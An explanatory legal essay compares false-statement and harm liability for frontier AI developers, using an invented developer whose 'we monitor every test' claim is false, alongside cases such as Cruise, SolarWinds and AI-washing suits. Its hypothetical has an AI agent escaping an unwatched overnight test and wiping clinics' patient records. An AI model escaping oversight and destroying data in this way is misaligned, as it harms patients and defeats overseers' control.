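# Liability for False Statements and Liability for Harms in AI Oversight

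## Two grounds for penalising an AI developer

AI developers publish statements about how safe their systems are. They also train, test and release those systems, which sometimes go wrong and hurt people. The law can penalise either activity. False-statement liability is a penalty that depends on proving that a statement, certification or report was false or misleading. Harm liability is a penalty, or an award of damages, that depends on the injury, loss or danger a company caused, whatever it said. Courts have long applied both to food, cars and company shares, but attempts to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are new. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets it at training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Kumayama, Levi and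 colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.

### An invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkmoor states on its website on 1 March, "We monitor every test of our models." The statement is false because engineers watch only the tests that run in office hours. About a third run overnight with no person or software watching. No harm results until 1 July, when an AI agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) gets out of an overnight test, reaches the internet and wipes the patient records of a chain of dental clinics.

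Under a false-statement rule, Larkmoor can be liable from 1 March. The clinics are irrelevant to that case, which would be equally strong if the agent had stayed where it was. Under a harm rule, Larkmoor becomes liable on 1 July, even if it had never published anything about monitoring. Some harm rules apply earlier because they cover danger as well as damage. A regulator that heard about the unmonitored tests in May might persuade a court to stop them that month.

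Either ground can exist without the other. If a cautious lawyer deletes the sentence in February, there is no false-statement case, but the clinics' case is about as strong as before and the overnight tests still run unwatched. If the sentence stays up and, by luck, no one is harmed for ten years, Larkmoor has misled people throughout that time, but there is no injured person to bring a claim.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

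Larkmoor's sentence is a testable claim, which means it is specific enough that evidence, such as a log from a single unwatched night, could show it to be false. By contrast, "safety is at the heart of everything we build" is too general for any log to disprove. It is puffery, which is praise or assurance so general that courts hold nobody could reasonably rely on it.

To create liability, a false statement usually has to be material as well, meaning that it mattered to the decision of the person or body that received it. A hospital choosing between two models might care if Larkmoor misstates how it watches dangerous tests, but no buyer would care if it misstated the number of desks in its safety team's office. Fraud laws also require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or recklessness. Larkmoor's chief executive has it if she read the overnight logs before approving the sentence,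 and probably has it if an engineer warned her and she chose not to look. She lacks it if a faulty dashboard showed full coverage and she had no reason to doubt it.

A certification is a signed statement by a named person or firm that a fact is true or that the company has satisfied a rule, so it is clear who made the claim. Suppose Larkmoor's head of safety signs a false certification so that a government department will buy the model. An engineer who knows it is false may then be able to bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps a share of any money recovered.

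Most harm cases depend on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The clinics would have to show that a careful developer would have watched its overnight tests and would have caught the agent in time by doing so. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove carelessness, and Larkmoor would pay for the records even if two engineers had watched every test. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, and a court can order the offender to stop it. The usual examples are a blocked road or a polluted river, but California's attorney general has now called an AI company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

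Even a strong harm case may not cost the developer much. A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If Larkmoor owns $50 million and its agent does $2 billion of damage, the last $1.95 billion of liability is no threat to it. A safe harbour, which is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions, may also apply. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes one that would protect developers in its private oversight scheme from tort claims (civil suits over wrongful injury) when a user misuses their model. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of the model, so it probably would not cover Larkmoor's overnight accident.

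Liability for a harm also depends on who caused it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that any liability regime for agents has to answer which actors should be liable and in what circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these questions are hard because it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and because responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the business that deployed it and the user. Larkmoor is an easy case because both the agent and the test were its own.

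### Both grounds in one statute

American consumer law includes both grounds. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has separate tests for unfairness and deception.

Under the FTC's (1983) test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. No one has to have been misled, and the agency does not have to prove actual injury (Fair, 2019). The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material, so Larkmoor looks to be in trouble on 1 March. Its best reply is probably that materiality concerns a consumer's choice of product, and that somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes does not choose it by how the laboratory monitors its experiments. That argument has some merit,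 but the presumption makes it hard to win.

The same policy statement calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept", on the view that a consumer who would have chosen differently but for the deception has already lost something. So even the deception test includes a form of harm, though it is much less substantial than wiped medical records and the agency can usually presume it.

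The FTC explained unfairness in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote its core into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that countervailing benefits do not outweigh. A company can meet this test without having made any statement. The letter excludes "trivial or merely speculative harms", but under a footnote a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough, so the FTC could in principle act against Larkmoor in May. It would still have to weigh that risk against the benefits of cheap overnight testing and any harm a remedy would do to innovation. The injury must also fall on consumers. Dental clinics that never dealt with Larkmoor are not obviously consumers in this sense, though their patients might be.

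The FTC used both powers against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and, the FTC alleged, took the card details of more than 619,000 people, with at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) sets out the two claims. The FTC pleaded that the company's weak security was an unfair practice, citing missing firewalls, card numbers in readable text, and at least one hotel system where the user name and the password were both "micros". It also pleaded that the company's privacy policy, which described encryption and firewalls, was deceptive. Only the unfairness claim was before the appeals court, which let it go ahead, but the judges reasoned that the broken promises in the policy helped to make the conduct unfair. In a passage quoted in Hunton's *Third Circuit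 Decides the FTC Will Be the Primary Authority*, they wrote that a company "does not act equitably" when it publishes a privacy policy to attract worried customers and then underinvests in security.

The FTC has recently preferred deception to unfairness as a ground for penalising AI developers. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, reports that the agency still pursues false claims about AI products but has pulled back from treating AI tools as unlawful in themselves. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews, partly because the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself created anything deceptive. This account may already be out of date, because on 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated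 Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation may not lead to an unfairness case, though, and the agency may still find deception easier to plead.

### Broken plans and direct standards

Lawmakers have two more options that don't require waiting for an accident. One depends on the safety framework, a document that frontier developers already publish. It sets out how a developer plans to assess and limit severe risks from its models, including, for example, what level of capability counts as dangerous and what precautions follow. A system card, by contrast, accompanies a particular model and reports on its tests, risks and safeguards.

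A rule can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, as the California Business and Professions Code (2025) does, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose Larkmoor had put its sentence in its framework as "we will monitor every test". On 1 March that would be a promise, and it would not be false if the managers meant it, so a rule that covers only false statements may not apply. Larkmoor would still violate a rule against breaking its framework on the first night it left a test unmonitored. The enforcer would compare Larkmoor's conduct with the text, and would not need to show that anybody had read or relied on it.

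That puts the rule somewhere between liability for statements and liability for conduct, because it penalises a developer for not doing what it said it would do. But Larkmoor writes its own framework, so next year it can promise to monitor tests only "where appropriate", which would be hard to breach.

Under a direct safety standard, an agency sets the rules instead of the developer. It might require developers to monitor every test of models above some level of capability, send inspectors, and fine any developer that falls short, whether or not that developer had promised to comply. Restaurant kitchens are regulated this way. The difficulty is that someone has to know what to require and keep the rules current. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, suggests that standards could draw minimum safety measures from what companies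 have already committed to. It also argues that a federal law would need to let an agency adjust its terms, since Congress can take years to amend a law.

Larkmoor's position under the four rules is as follows.

| Rule | What the enforcer must prove | When Larkmoor first breaks it | What would keep Larkmoor clear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The sentence was false or misleading, and usually that it mattered | 1 March, on publication | Monitoring every test, or changing the sentence |
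| Broken published plan | Conduct departed from the company's own plan | The first unwatched night after the plan appears | Monitoring every test, or writing a looser plan |
| Unsafe conduct | Conduct fell short of a standard that somebody else wrote | The first unwatched night after the standard takes effect | Monitoring every test |
| Harm | Injury, loss or danger, and that Larkmoor caused it; under negligence, also a lack of care | 1 July, or earlier if danger is enough | Any precaution that works, or luck |

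### Who can sue, and for what

Investors who bought shares at a price inflated by the false statement can sue for what they lost when the truth came out. They must prove scienter, and what happened at the clinics matters to their case mainly because it revealed the truth to the market. Customers can often seek refunds or damages under state consumer law, but not under the FTC Act, which private litigants cannot enforce, as *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced* notes. Injured people can sue in tort for damages. Their claim does not depend on what the website said, although a published promise to monitor counts against a company that now argues monitoring was unnecessary.

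Governments can usually ask for fines and for an order to stop. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, wants all of that on both grounds at once, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public". (Abatement means removing a hazard.)

The FTC has less power to penalise a first lie than its reputation suggests. The FTC (2025) says it can obtain a civil penalty when a company violates a final order, but a first offence under Section 5 ordinarily leads only to the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen explains, the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions does not let it go straight to court to obtain money. To win redress for consumers, the FTC must generally finish its administrative case and then show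 that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies may still pay to settle, as in the proposed orders DiResta describes, under which three companies would pay $930,000 between them over charges that they falsely claimed to offer a service that targeted adverts by listening to people's conversations. But unless Larkmoor also broke one of the agency's specific rules, its first lie could well lead to little more than an order against repeating it.

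### Why outsiders can rarely check

All of this assumes that somebody finds out. Larkmoor's customers and investors can read its framework and system cards, but not its logs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) states that "regulators cannot verify safety claims", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that full information about companies' risk management is not public. Even where publication is required, section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code lets a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it explains the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keeps the full text for five years.

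Investigators can find out more than readers can. The FTC can compel documents, testimony and written answers, and it sent demands to two developers in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). But an investigator needs a reason to start, and here the reason was that safety incidents had already happened.

So Larkmoor would be formally liable from 1 March but would probably hear from nobody until July. If it worried about discovery before then, it could pay people to watch the overnight tests, or it could take the sentence down, which is much cheaper. Which of the four rules makes developers safer, and which only changes what they say?

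## Proving that a safety claim was false under securities and consumer law

Larkmoor's statement, "We monitor every test of our models", was false from the day it was published, but anyone who sues over it has to prove more than that. How much more depends on who is suing, and investors have the hardest case to prove. Suppose Larkmoor's shares trade on a stock exchange and fell 12% on 2 July, when newspapers reported that nobody had been watching the overnight test. People who bought shares in the spring now want to recover their losses.

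Investors would sue under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule covers untrue statements of material fact and half-truths, where a company makes a statement misleading by leaving out a material fact. The best guide to how a court would apply it to AI safety claims is probably a March 2025 ruling about General Motors (GM) and its robotaxi business, Cruise, available on FindLaw as *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. In it, Judge Shalina Kumar lists what investors must show: a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

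### From falsity to loss

Falsity is hard to show mainly because investors have to show it so early. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint must identify each misleading statement and explain in detail why it was misleading. They normally can't demand the company's documents until a judge has allowed the complaint to proceed. The investors in the Cruise case met this requirement using former employees who spoke confidentially, press reports, and complaints sent to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Robotaxis break down in the street, where anyone can film them, but an unwatched test in a data centre leaves no such evidence. Larkmoor's investors would therefore probably need an engineer who had seen the logs and was willing to talk.

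A misstatement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought the truth significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Materiality was easy to argue in the case of Cruise, which was worth about $30 billion in early 2021, more than half of GM's market value over the period of the suit. It should also be easy to argue in the case of a company like Larkmoor that sells only AI models. The same statement from a company that earns most of its money from advertising might well be immaterial to its investors, even if its tests were just as dangerous.

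To prove scienter, investors must show more than carelessness. They need to show an intent to deceive, or recklessness, which courts treat as close to conscious disregard of an obvious danger. The complaint must also make a guilty state of mind at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, and courts assess each defendant separately. In practice, investors must find out which reports reached which executive. New state laws may help with that. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, point out that Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' internal reports of catastrophic risk. An executive who receives such a summary and then gives investors a more optimistic account will find it hard to claim ignorance.

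The link to share trading is easier to prove than it sounds. Cruise argued that its statements to journalists about an accident were unrelated to GM's stock. Kumar disagreed, because investment analysts would have considered those statements when valuing GM. On that reasoning, even a system card that Larkmoor wrote for engineers could have the required link if analysts read it.

The investors also do not need to have read the statement. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have been willing to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, and that anyone who bought at that price therefore relied on them. The company can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

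Loss and causation are especially hard to prove for safety claims. The investors must connect a fall in the share price to news that exposed the truth. Larkmoor would argue that its shares fell because the dental clinics were about to sue, so the accident caused the loss, not its safety claim. If no agent had escaped and no engineer had talked, the price would not have fallen and the investors would have no loss to recover.

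The SEC can bring its own case without proving reliance or loss, and negligence is enough under some of the fraud provisions it enforces. It is limited mainly by how many cases it wants to bring.

### Which wording the law can reach

All of this assumes a testable claim. Several doctrines protect other kinds of wording, and a company's lawyers will know them well.

Puffery is the simplest defense, because courts treat it as immaterial, which ends the case. A single word can determine whether a statement counts as puffery. Pao and colleagues advise companies to search their statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable one. Larkmoor's sentence contains one of these words.

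Securities law gives opinions partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), which concerned a company's stated belief that its contracts were lawful, the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still create liability if the speaker did not hold it, if it contains a false fact, or if leaving out facts about its basis makes it misleading. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. "We believe our monitoring is adequate" carries a similar risk if nobody at Larkmoor has ever looked at the monitoring. *Omnicare* arose under a different securities law, but lower courts have widely applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

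Companies are most protected when they say nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not disclosed a coming restriction on the fuel that one of its businesses stored. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with statements, even where another rule required the company to disclose the information. Investors can still sue over half-truths. Larkmoor's investors have no claim of this kind if it never mentions monitoring, but they may have one if it describes at length how two engineers watch each daytime test and doesn't mention the nights.

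Congress created a separate safe harbour for forecasts in the 1995 Act. In a private suit, a listed company is not liable for a forward-looking statement if it attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbour could cover "We expect to monitor every test by next January" but not "We monitor every test", which describes the present. The protection does not cover SEC cases or statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public.

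Warnings can also mislead investors. Facebook told investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, and investors alleged that the company already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let that claim go ahead. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. If Larkmoor's next annual report warned that an agent "could" escape from a test, its investors would make the same argument.

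### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the investors, the robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging, along with talking points that the car had stopped on impact. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled its whole fleet on 8 November. GM's shares fell 2% to 5% on each of three occasions as the news came out.

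People who had bought GM shares since February 2021 sued GM, Cruise and several executives over the statements about the accident and years of earlier claims about the technology. Kumar was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume that the investors' factual allegations were true, and no court has yet found that they are.

The investors said that "fully driverless" meant cars that needed no human help. They alleged that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per vehicle, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. But GM's executives had repeatedly explained that the phrase meant no safety driver sat in the car, Cruise had disclosed its remote operators, and California's regulations provided for them. Kumar did not dismiss the phrase as puffery, but concluded that a reasonable investor would have understood it in that narrower sense, in which it was true.

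One variation came out differently. Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, had said that the cars operated with "the human out of the loop", which a reasonable investor could take to exclude remote operators as well. That could be false. (The claim failed anyway, because the investors had too little evidence of what Ammann knew.)

A published scale of driving automation defines "Level 4" as a system that must do all of the driving within the conditions it is designed for and, when something goes wrong, bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that cars regularly stalled in traffic lanes and blocked emergency vehicles, and that remote staff directed the driving 2% to 4% of the time. If so, the cars arguably failed both requirements. Cruise replied that the scale allows stopping in the road as a fallback, but Kumar held that this was a factual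 dispute to be resolved later.

A third claim, that the cars were safer than a human driver, may be the most relevant to AI developers, who often compare their products with others. The investors' challenge to it failed because they gave no comparable figure for human drivers. They calculated that Cruise's crash rate, applied to all driving, would mean hitting children more than 27 times a day, but Kumar refused to guess how often human drivers do. A federal court in California had reasoned similarly about Tesla in 2024. An investor who wanted to show that Larkmoor's new model was not "safer than any rival" would also need safety data on the rivals, much of which is private.

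Frontier AI has no widely accepted equivalent of Level 4. When a developer reports that its model falls below a "high" risk threshold, the developer has usually defined that threshold itself. A court could still measure the claim against that definition, since the court in Kumar relied heavily on how GM and Cruise had explained their own terms, but a company can choose a lenient definition. Pao and colleagues, who are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, suggest using plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to measure against a standard. This is sensible advice for their clients, but following it would make safety claims less informative.

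### Who knew, and what regulators had heard

Kumar's rulings on scienter depended largely on what information each executive had allegedly received. Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann, allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened, briefings on the most serious safety assessments, and calls "almost every night" about broken-down cars. He had also boasted of knowing every inch of the technology's progress. Kumar found it plausible that he had at least recklessly disregarded the truth about "Level 4", and reached the same conclusion about the chief operating officer, Gil West. Mary Barra, who ran GM and chaired Cruise's board, attended meetings and received quarterly updates, but Kumar found this insufficient because the complaint did not show that the updates covered the particular failures that ruled out Level 4.

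What Cruise told regulators mattered more as evidence of knowledge than of falsity. Nobody disputed that the accident statements were misleading, so Kumar did not need the regulators' files to establish it. Pao and colleagues therefore overstate the role of the regulatory record when they write that the court used it as a benchmark, and that the gaps between it and Cruise's public account supported both falsity and scienter. Cruise had disclosed the dragging to some regulators and withheld the full video from others while it was giving the press a version without the dragging, and Kumar saw no legitimate reason for doing so. She also had a report that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to that report, Vogt insisted on approving every video and media statement, and he and other executives stuck to the incomplete story after learning about the dragging.

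Regulatory material also helped the investors link the "Level 4" claims to their losses, because the recall revealed how often a similar collision might recur. But California's regulations on remote operators helped Cruise defend the phrase "fully driverless". A frontier developer that files detailed incident reports therefore creates evidence that either side could use.

Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's own lawyers, reports that Kumar dismissed GM and its executives from the case in February 2026 because the remaining statements were not theirs. The investors continued their case against the Cruise defendants and had asked the judge to certify a class by June, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*. More than two and a half years after the accident, they were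 still some way from trial.

### The SolarWinds security statement

The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds came closer to testing whether a specific assurance was true. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described its password policy, access controls and methods of writing secure software. In 2020 the company discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Russian intelligence, had inserted malicious code into an update of its Orion product, potentially giving them access to the systems of thousands of customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

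Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues (2025) report in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He held that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts were puffery. He also rejected the complaints about its disclosures after the attack because they relied on hindsight about an investigation still in progress. He let the case proceed over what the company's Security Statement said about access controls and passwords. It didn't matter at that stage that the statement was on a website for customers, because investors could read it too.

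The evidence then turned out to be weaker than the SEC had alleged. In a joint list of undisputed facts filed in 2025, the agency acknowledged that SolarWinds had implemented much of what the statement described, including password complexity rules and role-based access, the subjects of the surviving claims. The SEC also had trouble showing scienter. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* notes that Brown had not drafted the statement, and that the company had published it nearly a year before its IPO, when it had no public investors to deceive.

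The SEC dropped the case for good on 20 November 2025, and no court ever decided whether the Security Statement was false. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion", and its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

It seems hard to prove a safety claim false partly because a company can generally follow a policy and still have embarrassing lapses. "We enforce complex passwords" may fairly describe a firm that failed to apply the rule to a few servers. Larkmoor would struggle to use that defence, because it wrote "every" and left a third of its tests unwatched.

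### Penalties for exaggerated AI claims

Regulators have had more success with companies that invented or inflated their AI, a practice known as AI washing. The SEC's first cases, in March 2024, were against two investment advisers. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* reports that Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000 over claims about AI-driven investing that the SEC found to be false. Individuals can face harsher penalties. Kubient, an advertising company, described successful results for its fraud-detecting AI when it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a year and a day in prison.

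Quinn Emanuel considers the case involving Nate, a shopping app, perhaps the most aggressive. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. Prosecutors and the SEC allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger raised over $42 million, according to Nisli in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. He has pleaded not guilty. Earlier defendants mostly settled without admitting anything, so a trial would be the first real argument in court about how far AI-washing liability extends.

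The FTC's cases against AI companies have led to payments of similar size. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000, and accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make any website accessible to disabled people. The truck maker Nikola agreed to pay the SEC far more, $125 million, in 2021, after its founder promoted the company with a video of a prototype that was in fact rolling downhill.

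Nearly all of these companies lied about what their product could do, and hardly any lied about how dangerous it was. The FTC probably came closest to bringing a case over a safety claim in 2024, when it alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well the AI scanners it sold to schools detected weapons. Evolv paid no fine, but it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The scanners were safety products, though, so the disputed claim was also about capability.

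The pattern exists because customers quickly find out when a robot lawyer writes a useless letter, but have no reason to notice that a model came out of an unmonitored test. They may be happy with that model for years.

### What a stock market listing changes

The basic anti-fraud rules apply whether a company raises money privately, as Nate did, or from the public. But Nisli explains that private fundraising is much less visible because the SEC does not routinely review the documents, so a fraud may go undetected unless an investor or whistleblower comes forward. Private investors also have no market price to rely on, and each generally has to prove that they personally relied on the false claim.

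When a developer lists its shares, it gains far more investors who could sue and a daily share price that shows their losses. It must also make regular filings, including prompt reports of material cybersecurity incidents under SEC rules that took effect in late 2023. IPO documents carry the strictest liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement even if nobody knew it was false, and also for leaving out facts that the law required it to include. A developer that has been vague about safety may therefore face the most liability for it when it goes public.

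Investors filed seven AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Cornerstone Research cited by Quinn Emanuel. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) presents the Cruise ruling and decisions about GitLab and Tesla as a preview of how courts will treat such claims.

It is not clear that anyone has yet brought a securities suit that depends on what a frontier developer said about safety. When four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026 over AI agents acting outside human control, they relied on California's consumer and competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own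 tech* (2026), the groups' main accusation is that the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks. This accusation is mostly about conduct, and it can succeed without a fall in any company's share price.

### Deceiving consumers

Consumer law is easier on the plaintiff in that the FTC's deception test does not require proof of scienter, reliance or loss. Larkmoor's chief executive could have trusted a faulty dashboard in good faith, and the safety claim would still be deceptive. Her state of mind matters mainly if the FTC later seeks redress for consumers.

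The FTC also treats an objective claim about a product as an implied promise that the company had a reasonable basis for it. This could have changed the outcome for Cruise's claim that its cars were "safer than a human driver". Investors lost on that claim because they had no comparison data. The FTC could have asked Cruise for the comparison data it had relied on, and having none would itself have been a violation. For AI safety claims, it seems much better to put the burden on the company, since it holds nearly all of the evidence.

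"Fully driverless" might also be judged differently under consumer law. The explanations that made it acceptable under securities law came from earnings calls, a safety report and state regulations, which investors might be expected to follow. Someone hailing a taxi is unlikely to have read any of them. The FTC looks at the overall impression an ordinary customer would get, and a clarification in a document that customers never see does little to correct that impression.

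State laws are broadly similar, though private plaintiffs have to prove more than the FTC does. In California, a consumer suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. Private plaintiffs there must also prove that a claim was false or misleading, since courts have not let them win merely by showing that the company lacked evidence for it. They don't need to prove intent to deceive.

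A consumer case against Larkmoor is still weakest on materiality, because an investor worried about lawsuits has a more obvious reason than a chatbot user to care how the company monitors its experiments.

### One sentence in four wordings

Suppose again that Larkmoor is publicly listed, that a third of its tests run unwatched, and that the chief executive read the overnight logs before approving one of these sentences for the website.

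| Wording | Investors under Rule 10b-5 | The FTC |
|---|---|---|
| "A person or an automated alarm watches every test of our models, day and night." | Strong on falsity and scienter | Strong, if consumers care |
| "We monitor our tests." | Arguable, as a half-truth | Arguable, and somewhat easier |
| "We believe our monitoring is strong." | Difficult, but possible | Difficult |
| "We care deeply about responsible testing." | No case | No case |

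One overnight log is enough to disprove the most precisely worded version of the safety claim, and the chief executive had read that log. Larkmoor's lawyers would focus on materiality and on what made the share price fall.

The claim "We monitor our tests" is true of two tests in three, so the parties would argue about what a reasonable reader takes it to mean, as in the dispute over "fully driverless". If Larkmoor had disclosed in its system cards that overnight tests ran unmonitored, investors would probably lose. The FTC might still win, because few customers read system cards.

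If the statement is "We believe our monitoring is strong", the chief executive can say that she sincerely thought two-thirds was a respectable figure. The investors' best reply, based on *Omnicare*, is that anyone reading the sentence would assume she knew of nothing that seriously conflicted with it, when she did. A judge could rule for either side. The FTC would also have trouble because "strong" has no fixed meaning against which to test Larkmoor's evidence.

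The last wording is puffery under both securities and consumer law. An email in which the chief executive admitted that testing bored her would not change the result, because the claim fails for lack of materiality regardless of her state of mind.

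## Using signed certifications

Larkmoor can avoid most lawsuits over its safety claims by publishing only vague statements such as "We care deeply about responsible testing". A certification removes that option because a statute or contract sets out what the company must state, and a named person has to sign that statement before the company can sell its product, collect payment or file its accounts.

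American law has two well-established systems of this kind. The False Claims Act penalises companies that lie to obtain federal money, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of listed companies to certify their companies' financial reports. In 2024, California's legislature considered a third, which would have required senior officers of AI developers to certify their companies' safety work under penalty of perjury.

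### From an invoice to triple damages

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors in the Civil War had billed the government for worthless or nonexistent goods. A case under the Act requires a claim, which is a request for federal money, such as an invoice to a government department or a clinic's request for reimbursement from a federal health programme. The Act does not cover a false statement on Larkmoor's website unless the statement helps the company get federal money.

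The claim must also be false or fraudulent. This is easy to show if a company bills for a hundred computers and delivers ninety, but much harder if it delivers what it billed for and breaks a rule in doing so. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by the public insurance programme Medicaid, received counselling at a clinic in Massachusetts. She reacted badly to a drug prescribed by a supposed psychiatrist there, and died of a seizure in 2009, aged 17. According to her parents, the prescriber was a nurse with no authority to prescribe unsupervised, and only one of the five people who treated Yarushka was properly licensed.

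The clinic's bills listed services such as "Individual Therapy", along with identification numbers that corresponded to particular jobs, but did not mention licences. The Court held that this could be enough for liability, because a company that makes specific representations about what it provided, while leaving out that it broke an important requirement, has told a half-truth. Lawyers call this theory implied certification. The Court did not need to decide whether every bare invoice implies that the company has followed all the rules, because the clinic had done more than ask for payment.

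The company must have known that the claim was false. Under the Act, "knowing" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) explains how to apply those terms to ambiguous wording. Medicare and Medicaid often limited what they paid for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Two pharmacy chains offered many customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices. A lower court ruled for the chains because someone could reasonably have read the phrase to mean retail prices. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach, holding that liability depends on what the chains believed when they submitted the claims, even if a lawyer later thinks of an innocent reading.

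Vague wording can defeat an investor's suit as puffery, whatever the speaker believed, but under the False Claims Act, ambiguity alone does not protect someone who thought the claim was false. The ambiguity may still help the company argue that the claim was true.

Materiality is often the hardest element to prove. A falsehood is material if it naturally tends to influence payment or is capable of influencing it, but the Supreme Court called the requirement "demanding" in Escobar. A department cannot establish that a rule is material merely by labelling it a condition of payment, or by showing that it could have refused to pay. Minor breaches are not material. If the government knew about a breach and still paid in full, that is very strong evidence that the breach was immaterial.

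A company that loses pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for every false claim. The U.S. Code sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, which inflation adjustments had raised to about $14,300 to $28,600 by 2025. These penalties can exceed the damages. In a case about HIV drug marketing, a judge ordered Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, to pay $360 million in tripled damages and about $1.28 billion in penalties, at $8,000 for each of nearly 160,000 claims.

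### Paying insiders to sue

None of this would help much if the government had to find the lies itself. In a qui tam suit, an insider files a complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of it, and gives the Justice Department a written account of the evidence. The department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the insider can continue alone. The Act also forbids employers to retaliate. It generally bars a second person from suing over the same facts, which gives insiders a reason to file quickly.

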